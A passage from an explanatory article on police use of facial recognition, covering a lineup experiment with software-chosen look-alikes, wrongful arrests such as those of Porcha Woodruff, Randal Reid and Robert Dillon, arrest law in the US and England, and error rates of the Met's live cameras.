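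Some lineups contained a new photograph of the offender. In the others, the researchers replaced him with an innocent look-alike, the man whose face the ArcFace algorithm scored as most similar to his. They took the look-alike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots and kept the same five fillers for each offender. The average cosine similarity between the offender and the look-alike rose from 0.18 in the smallest gallery to 0.41 in the largest.

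| Lineup | Picked the offender | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender present | 54.90% | – | 14.71% | 30.39% | 7.46 |
| Look-alike from 500 | – | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% | 5.80 |
| Look-alike from 5,000 | – | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% | 5.44 |
| Look-alike from 24,000 | – | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% | 6.18 |

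With the two smaller galleries, participants picked the look-alike only slightly more often than the average filler, so those lineups were close to fair. With the largest gallery, they picked the look-alike more than twice as often as the average filler (20.19% against about 8.5%). Participants were also almost as likely to pick someone from these lineups as from those that contained the offender.

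The researchers conclude that a larger gallery also makes people more confident in their mistakes. The evidence for this is weak. People were more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but the difference between the largest and the smallest could easily be due to chance. The averages also include people who picked a filler, so they do not measure confidence in the look-alike alone.

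### What a pick is worth

By Bayes' rule, a pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is the offender by the rate at which witnesses pick guilty suspects, divided by the rate at which they pick innocent ones:

gallery of 500: 54.90 ÷ 8.17 ≈ 6.7

gallery of 24,000: 54.90 ÷ 20.19 ≈ 2.7

The chance that the suspect is guilty after a pick therefore depends on the gallery and on how strong the case was beforehand.

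| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a pick, gallery of 500 | After a pick, gallery of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 13% |
| 45% | 85% | 69% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% |

If suspects have a 45% chance of being guilty before the lineup, like the top face in the earlier invented example, almost a third of those picked from the largest gallery's lineups would still be innocent. If the witness does not pick the suspect, the chance of guilt would fall from 45% to about 32% with that gallery.

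These multipliers are rough. The 20.19% figure comes from only 21 picks in 104 lineups, and sampling error alone could put the multiplier anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.1. Only eight men played the offender, and two were replaced partway through, so the lineups with the offender and those with the closest look-alikes did not use quite the same faces. All the faces were of black men, and the researchers did not analyse the participants' race, so the own-race effect may have influenced the results.

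The participants had also studied clear photographs minutes earlier, whereas a real witness may have seen a stranger for a few seconds, months before the lineup.

Police galleries are far larger than those in the experiment. The searchable British gallery holds more than 600 times as many images as the experiment's largest, so its closest look-alikes should resemble the person in the probe image even more. A reviewer may add to the problem by choosing the candidate who looks most like the probe to a human eye. However, the researchers searched with clear mugshots. With a blurred CCTV still, the software may pick someone who looks more like the still than like the offender, and a witness who saw the offender clearly could then reject that person more easily.

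### Evidence before the lineup

In 2020 Wells and other psychologists recommended that police have "evidence-based grounds" to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting that person in a lineup. The American Law Institute, which drafts model legal principles, similarly calls for "a substantial basis" to believe the suspect did it. Both standards apply regardless of how police found the suspect. Indiana law now requires other evidence when police have used facial recognition.

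The second table shows why. A pick from a lineup is quite reliable if the case is already strong, even when the suspect is a close look-alike, but if the case is weak, most of the people witnesses pick may be innocent. Evidence such as a phone's location or a fingerprint is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the suspect's face, and it can also rule someone out. A restaurant employee in Florida picked Robert Dillon from a lineup, but he lived more than 300 miles from the crime, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*.

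With a clear probe image and a strict threshold, a facial recognition match could in principle be strong enough to count as prior evidence, but only if police have good reason to think the offender is in the gallery.

Police could also take the fillers from the software's candidate list, so that all six people looked about equally like the offender. An innocent suspect would then be picked no more often than anyone else, and picking a filler does not lead to an arrest because police know that fillers are innocent. But witnesses would also find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect. Better fillers cannot make up for a weak case, so police would still need other evidence.

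### Porcha Woodruff

Even a witness who has spent hours with the offender may pick the wrong person. In January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that he had been carjacked at gunpoint, apparently with the help of a woman he had picked up earlier that day. Police searched for the woman using a still from petrol station footage, in which a hat hid her eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved the choice.

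The victim picked Woodruff's photograph the next day. He had told police that he drank with the woman, passed out and might have been drugged. He also said he had spent "multiple hours" with her, which made him sound like an unusually good witness. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) notes that the lineup photograph was a mugshot from 2015. The search had returned a different photograph, which the ACLU dates to 2019.

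Police had another lead. They caught a man driving the stolen car, and he identified the woman in the picture as "Trinidad", a Facebook friend. The victim had given the same name.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer who had requested the warrant, realised as soon as she saw Woodruff that she could not be the woman in the footage, filmed less than three weeks earlier. Woodruff was visibly pregnant, at eight months, and had a large rose tattoo on her right arm. The victim could not have seen either the pregnancy or the tattoo in an old photograph of Woodruff's face.

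Oliver testified that she told a superior about the mistake but could not disregard a valid warrant. She also told the magistrate, who released Woodruff on bond that evening. Woodruff went to hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. The case against her remained open until 7 March.

Woodruff sued Oliver and lost. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause. Nothing indicated that Oliver knew about the pregnancy or the age of the photograph when she requested the warrant. Woodruff argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have cleared her, but Levy found that Woodruff had cited no law requiring Oliver to investigate further.

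The ruling did not settle whether the facial recognition match had tainted the lineup. The ACLU had argued that it did, and Levy discussed the argument at length and with some sympathy. But Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt it, so Levy could not decide the case on that basis. She added that Oliver would probably have been immune from damages anyway, because no earlier case had given officers fair warning. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

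### Christopher Gatlin

The lineup that led to Christopher Gatlin's arrest was much worse. Police body cameras recorded it, and The Washington Post describes the footage in detail. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, leaving him with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. A detective used a blurred still of one attacker, whose face was partly covered by a hood and a surgical mask, to search a database of more than 250,000 mugshots, and the results included Gatlin.

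Eight months after the attack, officers visited Feldman with six photographs. He put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man, saying "I want to say it's him." The detectives did not immediately accept this. Feldman then retrieved Gatlin's photograph and said he was unsure which of the two it was. Detective Matthew Welle encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. When Feldman chose Gatlin, Welle said "Okay!" and told him to circle the photograph and sign it.

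Feldman's choice was the only evidence against Gatlin when police filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the footage and barred prosecutors from using the identification. The detectives had brought in a third officer to run the lineup impartially, but the judge found that Welle had interfered by suggesting which photograph showed the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

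The Notre Dame multipliers apply only if witnesses choose from their own memory. If police steer a witness, an innocent suspect may be almost as likely to be picked as a guilty one. The multiplier then falls towards 1, and the pick provides almost no evidence of guilt. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect cannot steer the witness towards it, even by accident.

Gatlin has sued the police. *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (ID Tech Wire, August 2026) reported that he had added Amazon Web Services to the case, alleging product liability over its face recognition software. The company says its terms prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations.

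### Trevis Williams

In New York, the victim's description already gave police evidence against the match. In February 2025, a woman who cleaned a Manhattan apartment building reported that a delivery man she had seen there before had exposed himself to her. According to The New York Times (2025), she described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and about 160 pounds. The software suggested Trevis Williams, who was 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds.

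*Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the Legal Aid Society, which defended Williams, reports that the police department's facial identification unit found no match in the first search. A few hours later, a unit in the intelligence division produced one. Legal Aid does not know whether the second unit used a different gallery or changed the search in another way. Either change could return a look-alike that the first search had not, and a witness would have no way of knowing that an earlier search had failed.

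The woman picked Williams from six photographs of black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and a detective recorded "Confident it is him." All six men fitted her description of the offender's face and hair, but she could not judge height or weight from photographs of faces. Police could have compared Williams's height and weight with the offender's before charging him. His phone's location data later put him about 12 miles away at the time of the crime.

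The police department says it had probable cause only after the victim identified Williams. A spokesman also cited his work history at Amazon, because the victim had described the offender as an Amazon delivery worker. But Williams told police he started making deliveries in April, two months after the crime, and they never asked Amazon who had been delivering to the building. He spent more than two days in jail, and the case was dismissed in July.

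### Alonzo Sawyer

Maryland transit police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in March 2022 over an assault on a bus driver, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU. Sawyer said he had been at his sister-in-law's house at the time. The false match seemed more convincing because someone who knew Sawyer identified him, and an acquaintance should be better than a stranger at recognising a suspect in a poor picture.

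A probation officer confirmed to police that Sawyer was the attacker. The Washington Post reports that police had pressured the officer to do this. Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront the officer, who apologised and withdrew the statement. Sawyer says he got out of jail only because of this. The local state's attorney later said Sawyer should never have been arrested.

The probation officer knew Sawyer but had not witnessed the assault, and so could only judge whether the attacker in a picture looked like him. A better test would have been for police to show the picture without naming anyone and ask whether the officer recognised the person. When police already have a name in mind and press for agreement, the person they ask may simply repeat their suspicion.

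### Identification procedures in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales follow Code D, a set of rules made under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. They normally show an eyewitness short video clips of the suspect and at least eight other people. An officer of at least inspector rank who is not involved in the investigation takes charge of the procedure. The suspect's lawyer can see the clips beforehand and object to them. The witness normally watches the whole set at least twice before answering.

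Several of these rules would have helped in the American cases. An independent officer is less likely to steer a witness as Welle did, and a newly filmed clip is more reliable than an eight-year-old mugshot. Police must also record the witness's first description of the offender before the procedure, which makes a mismatch like Trevis Williams's harder to overlook. A witness who guesses has an 11% chance of picking the suspect from nine people, compared with 17% from six. But a suspect chosen by the software for looking like the offender may still stand out from the other eight.

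The timing also differs. Police normally use the video procedure once they have reasonable grounds to suspect a particular person, the same standard of suspicion as for an arrest. This resembles the psychologists' recommendation, but it protects an innocent person only if the grounds include something besides a likeness. In Alvi Choudhury's case, Thames Valley Police relied on a match and its officers' own comparison of the faces. If police treat that as enough, a British witness may be shown the same kind of look-alike as an American witness, and the suspect may already have been arrested.

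## How a match becomes legal grounds for arrest

A match does not authorise an arrest, even if a witness seems to confirm it. American police can arrest someone in public without a warrant, but they generally need one to enter a home. After a retrospective search they often have time to apply for a warrant, and if they do, a judge decides whether there is probable cause. In England and Wales the arresting officer usually decides alone, under section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

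| | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the person | Probable cause | Reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| Need for the arrest | No separate test | Reasonable grounds to believe the arrest is necessary |
| Who decides beforehand | Often a judge, from an officer's sworn statement | Usually the arresting officer |
| Who must prove what in a later lawsuit | The arrested person must show there was no probable cause | The police must justify the arrest |
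| Officer's protection from damages | Qualified immunity | No equivalent |

### Can a match alone be probable cause?

The US Supreme Court has declined to define probable cause as a percentage, and police do not have to show that a suspect is more likely guilty than not. In the earlier invented example, the top face on the list had a 45% chance of being the right one, which is not clearly too low. With a real match, nobody knows this probability, and the similarity score does not measure it.

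*Plausible Cause* (2017), a law review article, argues that probable cause depends on explanation rather than statistics: police must be able to explain why the facts suggest a crime, and a judge must be able to examine their explanation. The article imagines software that picks out a New York apartment. On its view, police could not justify a search if the only grounds they could give the judge were the tool's performance rate.

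American courts accept some evidence that nobody can fully explain. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an alert from a drug-detection dog can supply probable cause if the dog has proved reliable in controlled tests. A police lawyer could argue that a well-tested algorithm deserves the same treatment. But a dog usually sniffs a car that police have already stopped, while a face search picks one person out of millions, which leaves far more room for a false match.

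### Suspicion and necessity in England and Wales

Suspicion is a low standard. The judges in *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1969), which English courts still follow, called it "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". The arresting officer must personally suspect the person, and the facts known to that officer must make the suspicion reasonable. Officers may rely on what colleagues tell them, but the House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that an order to arrest someone is not enough on its own.

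English courts do not appear to have settled whether a retrospective match alone gives reasonable grounds. An officer who knows only that the software returned a name has a weak case. The case is stronger if the officer has also compared a clear still with the photograph, although the software selected that photograph for its likeness.

Under Code G, the official code of practice on arrest, the officer must also consider any available facts that might dispel suspicion, including the person's own claims of innocence, such as an alibi given at the door. But the Court of Appeal held in *Castorina* (1988) that police with reasonable grounds do not have to make further inquiries before an arrest.

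A match does not show that an arrest is necessary, which is a separate legal requirement. The officer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary for a purpose listed in the Act, such as preventing injury or finding out someone's name. The broadest purpose is "the prompt and effective investigation of the offence". It may justify arresting a burglary suspect if police want to search the suspect's home before stolen goods disappear. Police will find it harder to rely on this purpose if the suspect would come to a police station voluntarily. In 2011 the High Court ruled that West Midlands Police had unlawfully arrested a teacher who had come to the station voluntarily.

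At the station, a custody officer decides whether police need to detain the suspect, but doesn't normally reconsider the grounds for the arrest. Police need a magistrate's permission only if they want to hold someone without charge for more than 36 hours. Someone released sooner may therefore never come before a judge unless they sue, as Alvi Choudhury is doing.

### The sworn statement

To get an arrest warrant, an American officer swears to the facts in a written statement called an affidavit. The judge usually decides from that document without hearing from the suspect, and may accept second-hand information. If the officer leaves something out, the judge is unlikely to notice.

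The main remedy comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), in which the Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge a warrant if the officer who swore the affidavit lied or showed reckless disregard for the truth. Lower courts have extended this to omissions. They remove the false statements, add the missing facts and ask whether the corrected affidavit would still show probable cause. A merely careless mistake does not invalidate the warrant.

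Even a deliberate omission makes no difference if the other evidence is strong enough. lexingtonky.news' *Lexington detective wins dismissal in suit over 2022 murder arrest* describes a Kentucky case, unrelated to facial recognition, in which a man said a detective had left out evidence pointing to other suspects. The judge assumed the man was right about those facts but still found probable cause and ruled for the detective.

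### Randal Quran Reid

The day after Thanksgiving in 2022, police stopped Randal Quran Reid near Atlanta, Georgia, and told him he was wanted in Louisiana, where he had never been. Andrew Bartholomew, a detective with the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, had obtained a warrant to arrest him over the theft of designer handbags. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that Bartholomew's only basis for identifying Reid was a match from Clearview AI, a company that searches photographs collected from the internet.

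Bartholomew did not mention facial recognition in his affidavit. According to Techdirt's *How Reckless Cops Relying On Questionable Facial Recognition Tech Can Destroy Lives*, he named Reid as one of the thieves, citing "a credible source". Fortune (2023), citing Reid's lawsuit, reports that Bartholomew also referred to stills from the footage and said that Reid's licence photograph appeared to match the suspect's description.

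A judge would naturally take "a credible source" to mean a person who knew something about Reid or the theft. The photograph only repeated the software's comparison, though it seemed to support this source. If Bartholomew had named the software, the judge could have asked how many other faces it returned, how clear the still was and whether anyone had checked that Reid was in Louisiana. A warrant adds little protection when the judge cannot ask these questions, because the judge approves the officer's description of the evidence without knowing what the evidence was.

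The warrant also made the match look stronger to other police. A detective in Baton Rouge used Bartholomew's identification to get a second warrant against Reid for a similar theft. Two agencies now wanted Reid, but both warrants were based on the same search. The judge who signed the Jefferson Parish warrant also signed warrants against two other people for the same theft, again based on "a credible source". The sheriff's office later withdrew those too.

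Reid spent six days in jail. The sheriff's office cancelled the warrants after his lawyer pointed out physical differences between him and the man in the footage, and phone records later showed he had been in Georgia. In January 2023 a deputy chief reminded commanders that they needed other evidence before arresting someone on a match.

One of Reid's lawyers called the affidavit "at best misleading". A sheriff's spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that the office does not comment on pending litigation (*Facial recognition wrongly put a Black man in jail. He wants justice*). The office settled for $200,000 in May 2025 without admitting fault, so no court decided whether Bartholomew had deliberately misled the judge.

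Lawyers have made similar allegations elsewhere. The ACLU of Georgia says Maryland police hid their use of the software from the court when they sought a warrant for Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail. The ACLU of Ohio says police in that state concealed a Clearview search when they applied for a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home in a murder case. A trial judge threw out evidence from the home search, and prosecutors appealed.

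In Tolbert's case, the software had searched for a man filmed in a shop, so even a correct match would have identified only that man, not the gunman. A detective thought he was the gunman because of his "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to testimony quoted in Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. In a brief supporting Tolbert, NACDL argued that the detective had presented this inference to the judge as a fact.

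Defendants can challenge a hidden search only if they find out about it. Criminal Legal News describes a police report in which officers write that they "identified the suspect vehicle" after reviewing footage, without mentioning the software that identified it. By the time a defence lawyer sees the file, it may consist mostly of evidence that police found after the search.

Judges can take software into account when they know police used it. In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a drink-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to help write the report. The judge said this made it impossible to determine probable cause (Hatchett, 2026, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*). But disclosing a facial recognition match may make a weak case look scientific if police exaggerate the match's strength.

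### Robert Dillon

The judge in Robert Dillon's case knew that police had used facial recognition. Dillon, who is from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. The following allegations come from the ACLU's amended complaint of July 2026.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave the restaurant with him. An officer later used his phone to photograph a screen showing the security footage. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The lawyers believe that police used these photographs for the search, although police could have exported a clearer image from the video. The lawyers also allege that the picture fell below accepted quality standards, but give no measurement of the face.

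Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, circulated the pictures to other agencies. On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed him about a search. O'Connell recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe Walters sent no warning that the match was only a lead, and no information about other candidates.

O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, except to pass the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell replied, "I'm convinced it's you."

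In January a restaurant manager, Brenda Wilson, picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been at work that night but had not seen or heard everything the man did. She had told O'Connell that the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times. This made her a better witness than someone who had glimpsed a stranger once, but it was also a reason to doubt that the man was Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles away.

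O'Connell also checked licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell applied for a warrant. A judge signed it the next day.

In the application, O'Connell cited the "93% match" and wrote that Wilson had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". The judge could easily have read this as two independent identifications. Dillon's lawyers say that O'Connell left out:

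- Wilson's description of the man as a regular, and the distance to Dillon's home
- the phone call, including Dillon's denial and his description of the scar
- the licence plate results
- the poor quality of the picture
- his own department's policy that matches are "strictly investigative leads"

The lawyers also say he implied that Wilson had witnessed the crime. Under the *Franks* test, a court would correct the affidavit and look at what remained. The match and Wilson's confident choice would still count against Dillon, and American courts often accept a witness's identification as probable cause unless police have reason to doubt it. Dillon's denial would carry little weight, since guilty people also deny crimes. The licence plate results would help him somewhat, but he could have used another car. His best argument is that Wilson thought she recognised a regular customer, who would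 almost certainly have lived nearby. If she was wrong about that, her identification was worth much less.

Police arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, in front of his wife, and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

Jacksonville Beach police have said publicly that warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, and that "it is solely their decision whether or not to move forward". This defence is weaker because the prosecutors had not received the missing facts. Walters, who allegedly called the result a 93% match, works for the Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters. The sheriff said that if an officer offered him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

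The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs Florida's statewide face search system, which the ACLU said in June had misidentified Dillon. The office said that finding probable cause solely because someone's photograph appeared in the results was wrong. Dillon originally sued the office too, but the amended complaint does not name it as a defendant.

### Qualified immunity

Dillon is suing under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people seek damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights. Even if an officer violated Dillon's rights, qualified immunity prevents a damages award unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, that usually requires an earlier court decision on similar facts, from which the officer should have known that the conduct was unconstitutional.

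Supporters of qualified immunity argue that officers should not have to pay damages for failing to predict how judges will apply the law to a new situation. Cushing objects in *qualified immunity* that courts demand an almost exact match with an earlier case. He quotes an appeals judge, Don Willett, who described a Catch-22: "Plaintiffs must produce precedent even as fewer courts are producing precedent." Judges can grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law, so the next person may have no precedent to cite either. This is a particular problem for cases involving new technology such as facial recognition, as Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit showed.

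Immunity does not protect every officer who arrests the wrong person. According to the Institute for Justice (2025), a court allowed a Florida woman to continue her lawsuit against officers who had overlooked obvious evidence that she was not the person they wanted. Courts have also long held that officers may not deliberately mislead a judge to get a warrant. Dillon's lawyers can rely on that rule by focusing on what O'Connell left out, so they do not need an earlier case about facial recognition.

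They are also suing the city, which cannot claim qualified immunity. To win, they must show that its policies or training caused the violation. Jacksonville Beach's written policy required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the software's results, but did not specify how to make that determination. The lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a lineup was enough.

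### Osorio v. Kilmer

In 2024, police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of check fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that Kilmer relied solely on the match and did not properly verify his identity, although the department's policy treats matches only as leads.

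Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown that the alleged misconduct violated clearly established law. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss it and denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

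The judge saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he came to identify Osorio as the man at the bank. The case therefore concerns both the weak match and what Kilmer told the judge who issued the warrant.

The ruling binds only the parties to the case, so other federal trial judges, even in the same district, may disagree with it. A decision by the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court above Meredith's, would bind federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It would also make it much harder for officers there to argue that the law was unclear.

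Meredith has not found Kilmer liable. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim. Kilmer can dispute those facts later and claim immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. If the evidence shows that he had other grounds for suspecting Osorio, the principle about uncorroborated matches may not decide the case.

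This principle should already be familiar to police in Kentucky, because a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that facial recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. But a breach of police policy does not automatically violate the Constitution, so a binding court decision would protect people like Osorio more than the policy does.

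It might not help people whom a witness has also picked from a lineup. The warrants for Robert Williams, Woodruff and Dillon all relied on such a choice, so police could argue that those matches were not "uncorroborated". That argument depends on courts accepting a witness's choice of a look-alike as corroboration, a question the judge in Woodruff's case discussed but did not decide.

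## Live cameras and watchlists in Britain

With live facial recognition, police look for people on a watchlist as they pass through a crowd, whereas in a retrospective search they try to identify someone after a crime. A false match by a live camera can therefore bring officers to an innocent passer-by within seconds. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) began testing live cameras in 2016 and has used them operationally since January 2020.

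### Building the watchlist

In April 2026, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey ruled on a challenge to the Met's policy. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* describes the force's procedure in detail.

The policy allows police to use live cameras at crime hotspots and in places where missing people are likely to be. Police may also use them to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or to find someone who, according to specific intelligence, is in the area. To find hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local policing area.

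At a hotspot, the watchlist may include people whom police reasonably suspect of the kinds of offence common there, or of serious crime anywhere. It may also include people wanted by the courts and some people under court orders. Someone on the list may therefore have no conviction, and police may not want to arrest them.

Across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the average watchlist held 15,537 people. The cameras found about 0.06% of them, or roughly nine people per deployment. The searchable gallery in the Police National Database is about 1,000 times larger, so a live camera has far fewer chances to find a look-alike.

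### From the camera to the stop

The system alerts officers if a passing face scores above the threshold against anyone on the watchlist. The Met raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 in July 2024. When there is no alert, the system deletes the template immediately and blurs the person's face on the operator's screen.

Officers near the camera compare the passer-by's picture with the one from the watchlist and decide whether the match is plausible. Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, but there is a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person. They can then ask questions, look at identity documents and check police records.

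The policy also says that an alert alone does not give officers sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone, and that they should make further enquiries first. If someone does not cooperate, an officer who honestly believes an arrest is necessary may arrest them and make those enquiries as soon as possible afterwards.

Officers on the street have to judge a match before the person walks away, so they have less time than a reviewer at a desk to enlarge the pictures, look for other photographs or ask a colleague. At one deployment outside the Westfield shopping centre in west London, about 97 faces passed the camera every minute. This time pressure may make officers rely more on the software, although Hua and colleagues found mixed results on its effects.

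An alert also resembles the "same person" label that influenced volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. Nearly all of the Met's recent alerts have been correct, so officers have good reason to trust the next one and may find a rare mistake harder to notice.

Officers on the street can compare the watchlist picture with the person in front of them. They can also see the person's height, build and age, and ask for a name. Nobody appears to have made such a comparison in Robert Williams's case until he had spent a night in custody.

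### Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, officers near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, a black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that supports young people affected by violence. A live camera had flagged him because the software matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The brother was on bail over an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

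The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, according to Holgate and Farbey. They questioned him anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone, and they ended the stop after checking police records about his brother. Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* says that the stop lasted almost 30 minutes and that he had shown several identity documents.

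The software had probably measured a real likeness between the brothers, as it did with the identical twins in the National Physical Laboratory's test. The officers' doubts suggest that they did not simply defer to the software. Their mistake was leaving Thompson to prove who he was. They could presumably have checked his brother's record, which helped to end the stop, before demanding fingerprints.

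Thompson sued, and in December 2024 the Met agreed to pay him a settlement. No court has decided whether the stop was lawful.

Officers can also photograph someone with a phone to run a face check, which the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page lists among the typical police uses of facial recognition. The officer chooses whom to check, so the software does not scan a crowd, and a close photograph should be clearer than most CCTV stills. However, a phone check would be a poor way to test a live alert like Thompson's, because his new photograph would probably look like his brother too. Checking a fingerprint or the name on a document avoids this problem.

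### Two false alert rates

The Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. South West Londoner puts the share of alerts that were false at 0.56%, which implies about 2,140 alerts in total.

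| Met live facial recognition, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 3.5 million |
| Alerts | About 2,140 |
| False alerts | 12 |
| Arrests | 1,010 |

The false alert rate depends on whether the 12 errors are divided by faces or by alerts:

per face scanned: 12 ÷ 3,500,000 ≈ 0.0003%, or one in about 290,000

per alert: 12 ÷ 2,140 ≈ 0.56%, or one in about 180

The Met prefers to report false alerts as a share of faces scanned, which measures the risk to someone walking past a camera. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force's figure of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025. Critics usually look at the share of alerts that are false, which shows how often an alert would send officers to the wrong person. By that measure, the technology looked much worse in 2020, when 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false, than it does now.

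The share of alerts that are false depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. If the Met's cameras had produced only 12 correct alerts in 2025, half of its alerts would have been false, even though the number of false alerts per face scanned would have been the same.

British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces in a test of live cameras at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was about 0.0003% per face scanned, the same as the Met's, but 100% of alerts were false. A single alert is too few for a reliable estimate of either rate, but an officer at a station would have had less reason to trust an alert than an officer at a Met deployment.

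Even a low false alert rate can produce many false alerts if police scan enough people. The rate also rises with the length of the watchlist. In a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, using a match threshold of 0.60, the Met's software falsely flagged about one face in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.

The Met's false alerts have become much rarer since it raised the threshold. Between January and early September 2024, it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. The rate per face in 2025 was almost nine times lower. The higher threshold probably explains much of the fall, but other causes, such as changes in the watchlists or camera positions, could also have contributed.

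Of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, eight were black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on how many of the people scanned were black. If half were, and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, at least eight of ten people falsely flagged would be black about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, this would happen about 0.04% of the time.

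Even a significant imbalance would not prove that the software was biased, because a watchlist with many black people on it gives black passers-by more possible look-alikes. The laboratory's 2023 test found no statistically significant differences by race or gender at 0.60, according to a Met witness whose account the claimants did not dispute.

Almost all of the alerts in 2025 were correct, but fewer than half led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in the year to September 2025 were not wanted for arrest. Some were probably on the watchlist because of court orders, and officers may only have needed to check that they were complying with them.

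### Colin McMahon

Neither false alert rate includes alerts for innocent people whom police put on the watchlist by mistake. Police probably made this mistake with Colin McMahon, a 59-year-old roofer.

In October 2025, McMahon was walking down Harlesden High Street in north-west London when he saw a facial recognition van. Three officers surrounded him and accused him of stealing £300 worth of furniture from Ikea that February. Starkey (2026) reports in *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach' as facial recognition cameras wrongfully identifies 59-year-old* that he was 10 miles away at the time of the theft, leading an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. Big Brother Watch (2026) says in *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* that police held him for 24 hours. Magistrates acquitted him in early 2026.

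Starkey blames the live cameras for the misidentification, but the Met's reply, quoted in the article, covers only retrospective facial recognition, which the Met describes as a way to generate "intelligence leads". The Met also says none of its false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest, so it evidently does not count McMahon's alert as false.

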